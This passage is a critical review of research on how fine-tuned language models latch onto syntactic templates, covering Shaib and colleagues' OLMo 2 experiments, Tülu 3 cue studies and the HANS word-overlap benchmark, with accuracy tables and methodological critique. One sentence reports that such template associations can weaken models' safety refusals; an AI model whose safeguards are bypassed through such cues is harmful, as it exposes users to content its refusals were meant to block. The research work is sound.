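Shaib and colleagues made this difference as large as possible by giving each relation a single template that no other relation used. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations. Each template made up all the examples for its own relation and, if the relations were equally common, about 6% of the whole set.

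The sentences also had to avoid naming the relation. "Paris is located in" would reveal that the answer is a place, so the researchers used vague statements that one thing is associated with another. They then changed the wording in four ways. The table shows the prompts for the country relation, with Paris as the subject and "France" as the original answer.

| Condition | Change | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
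| Exact | None | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonym | Similar words, same template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
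| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

In the cross-domain tests, each prompt combined a subject from one relation with the template of another. For example, Paris could appear in the genre template, as in "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with". The correct answer was still "France".

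### Accuracy within and across domains

The researchers fine-tuned base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 at three sizes. Each cell shows accuracy with the relation's own template first and with another relation's template second.

| Accuracy (%), own template → other template | Instruct 1B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 13B | Base 1B | Base 7B | Base 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 | 91 → 35 | 92 → 47 | 94 → 37 |
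| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 | 92 → 35 | 92 → 44 | 92 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 | 91 → 38 | 91 → 45 | 92 → 43 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 | 14 → 18 | 28 → 28 | 7 → 9 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 | 47 → 42 | 60 → 55 | 81 → 55 |

High accuracy on antonym items is a bad sign because the original answer still counts as correct even though the prompt no longer makes the original claim. A model that used the whole sentence should often answer differently. Memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, cannot fully explain the high accuracy. A model relying on them would give the same answer under any template, but accuracy fell by 37 to 57 points on exact, synonym and antonym items when the template came from another relation.

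Larger models were not steadily more robust to templates that pointed to a different relation. On exact items, switching to such a template lowered the instruct models' scores by 51, 41 and 54 points, from smallest to largest, and the base models' scores by 56, 45 and 57. Size helped much more with paraphrases in the relation's own domain, where the instruct models' scores rose from 53% to 84%.

Earlier instruction tuning also gave little protection. On exact items with another relation's template, the instruct models beat the base models by 7, 4 and 3 points. Because both versions were then fine-tuned on synthetic data, this comparison tests whether existing post-training prevents a model from learning a new shortcut, not whether ordinary instruction tuning creates one.

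The base models had probably already seen instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late stage of base-model training on a data mix called Dolmino, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists Flan instruction data carried over from the first Dolmino mix. Comparing OLMo 2's base and instruct versions may therefore understate the effect of instruction data.

### Did the template override the meaning?

Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. Their experiment clearly shows that fine-tuning made answers depend on the sentence pattern, but it gives weaker support for their conclusion because the vague prompts contain little meaning to override. For example, "shares an established relationship with" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country. During fine-tuning, the template was the main clue, apart from the subject, to which relation the answer should express, so using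 it was a sensible way to reduce errors.

The models' mistakes support this reading. One prompt used a template for the relation "instance of" and ended "a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but OLMo 2 7B Instruct answered "province", which is the right kind of answer for that template. A stricter test would use a template from another relation in a sentence stating explicitly that the answer should be a country.

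The antonym items have a similar problem. To "lack a superficial detachment" from something can mean to be connected to it, so "France" is a defensible answer to the example in the table. Another antonym prompt says that the subject "rarely connects to" the object, which reverses the claim more clearly. But a model could still fail on that prompt just because it overlooks negative words, as GPT-3 did on NeQA.

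The disfluent results are also evidence against a purely grammatical shortcut. The disfluent prompts have the same sequence of parts of speech as the exact ones, so a model that used only that sequence would do equally well on both, but its accuracy on the disfluent prompts was between 7% and 28%. The paper opens with a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but most nonsense prompts in the synthetic test did not produce the original answer. The models may have relied partly on small connecting words. The antonym example keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the exact prompt, while the disfluent one keeps only "to".

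The results also lack scores from before the synthetic fine-tuning. OLMo 2 might do badly on all these vague prompts without this fine-tuning, in which case the fine-tuning may have taught it to answer under one template without making it worse under the others. The drop between domains shows that the new skill was tied to its template, but not that the model lost an ability.

### Existing instruction data

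Shaib and colleagues used the Flan 2022 collection, part of which was in OLMo 2-Instruct's tuning data, to look for the same problem outside the synthetic data. They tested OLMo 2 7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick without fine-tuning them on the synthetic set. The main tests used Sentiment140, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of tweets, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations.

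The researchers could not determine exactly which items had appeared with which templates in training, so they relied on the models' answers. They counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model got the item right under the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it got the item wrong. They excluded items that a model got right under every template, then changed the wording and compared the two groups.

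| Accuracy (%), in-domain → cross-domain | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, antonym | e-SNLI, synonym | e-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 |

OLMo 2 and both GPT models did worse on the cross-domain items, which the researchers interpret as reliance on templates. They attribute Llama 4's steadier e-SNLI scores to memorisation. OLMo 2's accuracy also fell from 53% to 36% on synonym items from a news summarisation set, and from 33% to 10% on those from a commonsense set.

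Ordinary prompt sensitivity could produce the same drops. A model that has learned no link between templates and topics may still perform better with some prompts than others. It will get more items right with those prompts, which then count as in-domain. Replacing a few words with synonyms doesn't remove their advantage, so accuracy will again be higher in-domain. Defining the groups by the model's own answers therefore makes prompt sensitivity hard to distinguish from a learned link between templates and topics.

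OLMo 2's scores on Sentiment140 do not closely match the pattern the researchers predict for template reliance, either. They expect in-domain accuracy to stay high on antonym and disfluent items, but OLMo 2 scored 46% on the antonym items and 15% on the disfluent ones. Those scores better fit their description of a model that links a task to particular words than of one that links it to grammar.

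Some of the samples may also be very small. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 across the four altered conditions are all multiples of one eighth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, so they could come from as few as eight and nine items. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets, so the researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They did not test a base model on the Flan data, so we can't conclude from these results that instruction tuning caused the drops. They also report that such associations can weaken a model's safety refusals.

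### Cues traced to the data in Tülu 3

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that ordinary tuning data can teach a model such cues. The paper studies Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 with public training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 tuning prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response rejects the claim. The tuned model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because the question had the same form.

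Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the false claims, or adding true ones with ordinary answers, made the models less likely to reject true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Changing the data changed the models' behaviour, so this is direct evidence of a cause, which the Flan comparison does not provide.

Layout can have a similar effect. Tülu 3's tuning data includes information-extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. When the researchers gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the same layout, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The layout seems to have led the model to answer without working through the problem. Qwen2 7B's results hardly changed, which suggests that the new layout did not make the questions much harder. Another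 model tuned from the same Llama base would be a better control.

### How this compares with word overlap

The word-overlap heuristic that HANS tests also comes from a regularity in training data. MNLI has a few examples that contradict the heuristic, but the synthetic OLMo 2 data had no exceptions to the link between template and relation. Both regularities can affect a model while covering little of the data. The MNLI examples that support word overlap make up about 0.5% of that training set, and the false invention questions make up about 0.03% of Tülu 3's.

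Word overlap and template cues affect different parts of the task. A model that uses word overlap instead of comparing the premise with the hypothesis gives wrong answers even when it has identified the task as NLI. A template cue affects which task the model performs or what kind of answer it gives. Instruction tuning could therefore weaken reliance on word overlap while strengthening reliance on templates.

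Counterexamples can weaken a shortcut, but they have to be varied. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT then did very well on HANS. In a further test, they withheld some sentence types from the added data. When the only passives added were not entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the added data, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

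Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each subject area. They have not tested this, but Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that they hope to study it in future work, along with reasoning models. Variety alone would not remove the cue as they define it. With 17 equally common relations and one template for each, a template is 17 times as common in its own relation as in the whole dataset. With ten templates for each relation, each template makes up 10% of its relation and about 0.6% of the dataset, so the ratio is still 17. FLAN's ten templates per dataset have the same weakness wherever a template belongs to only one task. The ratio falls to 1 only if every relation uses each template at the same rate, so that the model has to identify the task from the words.
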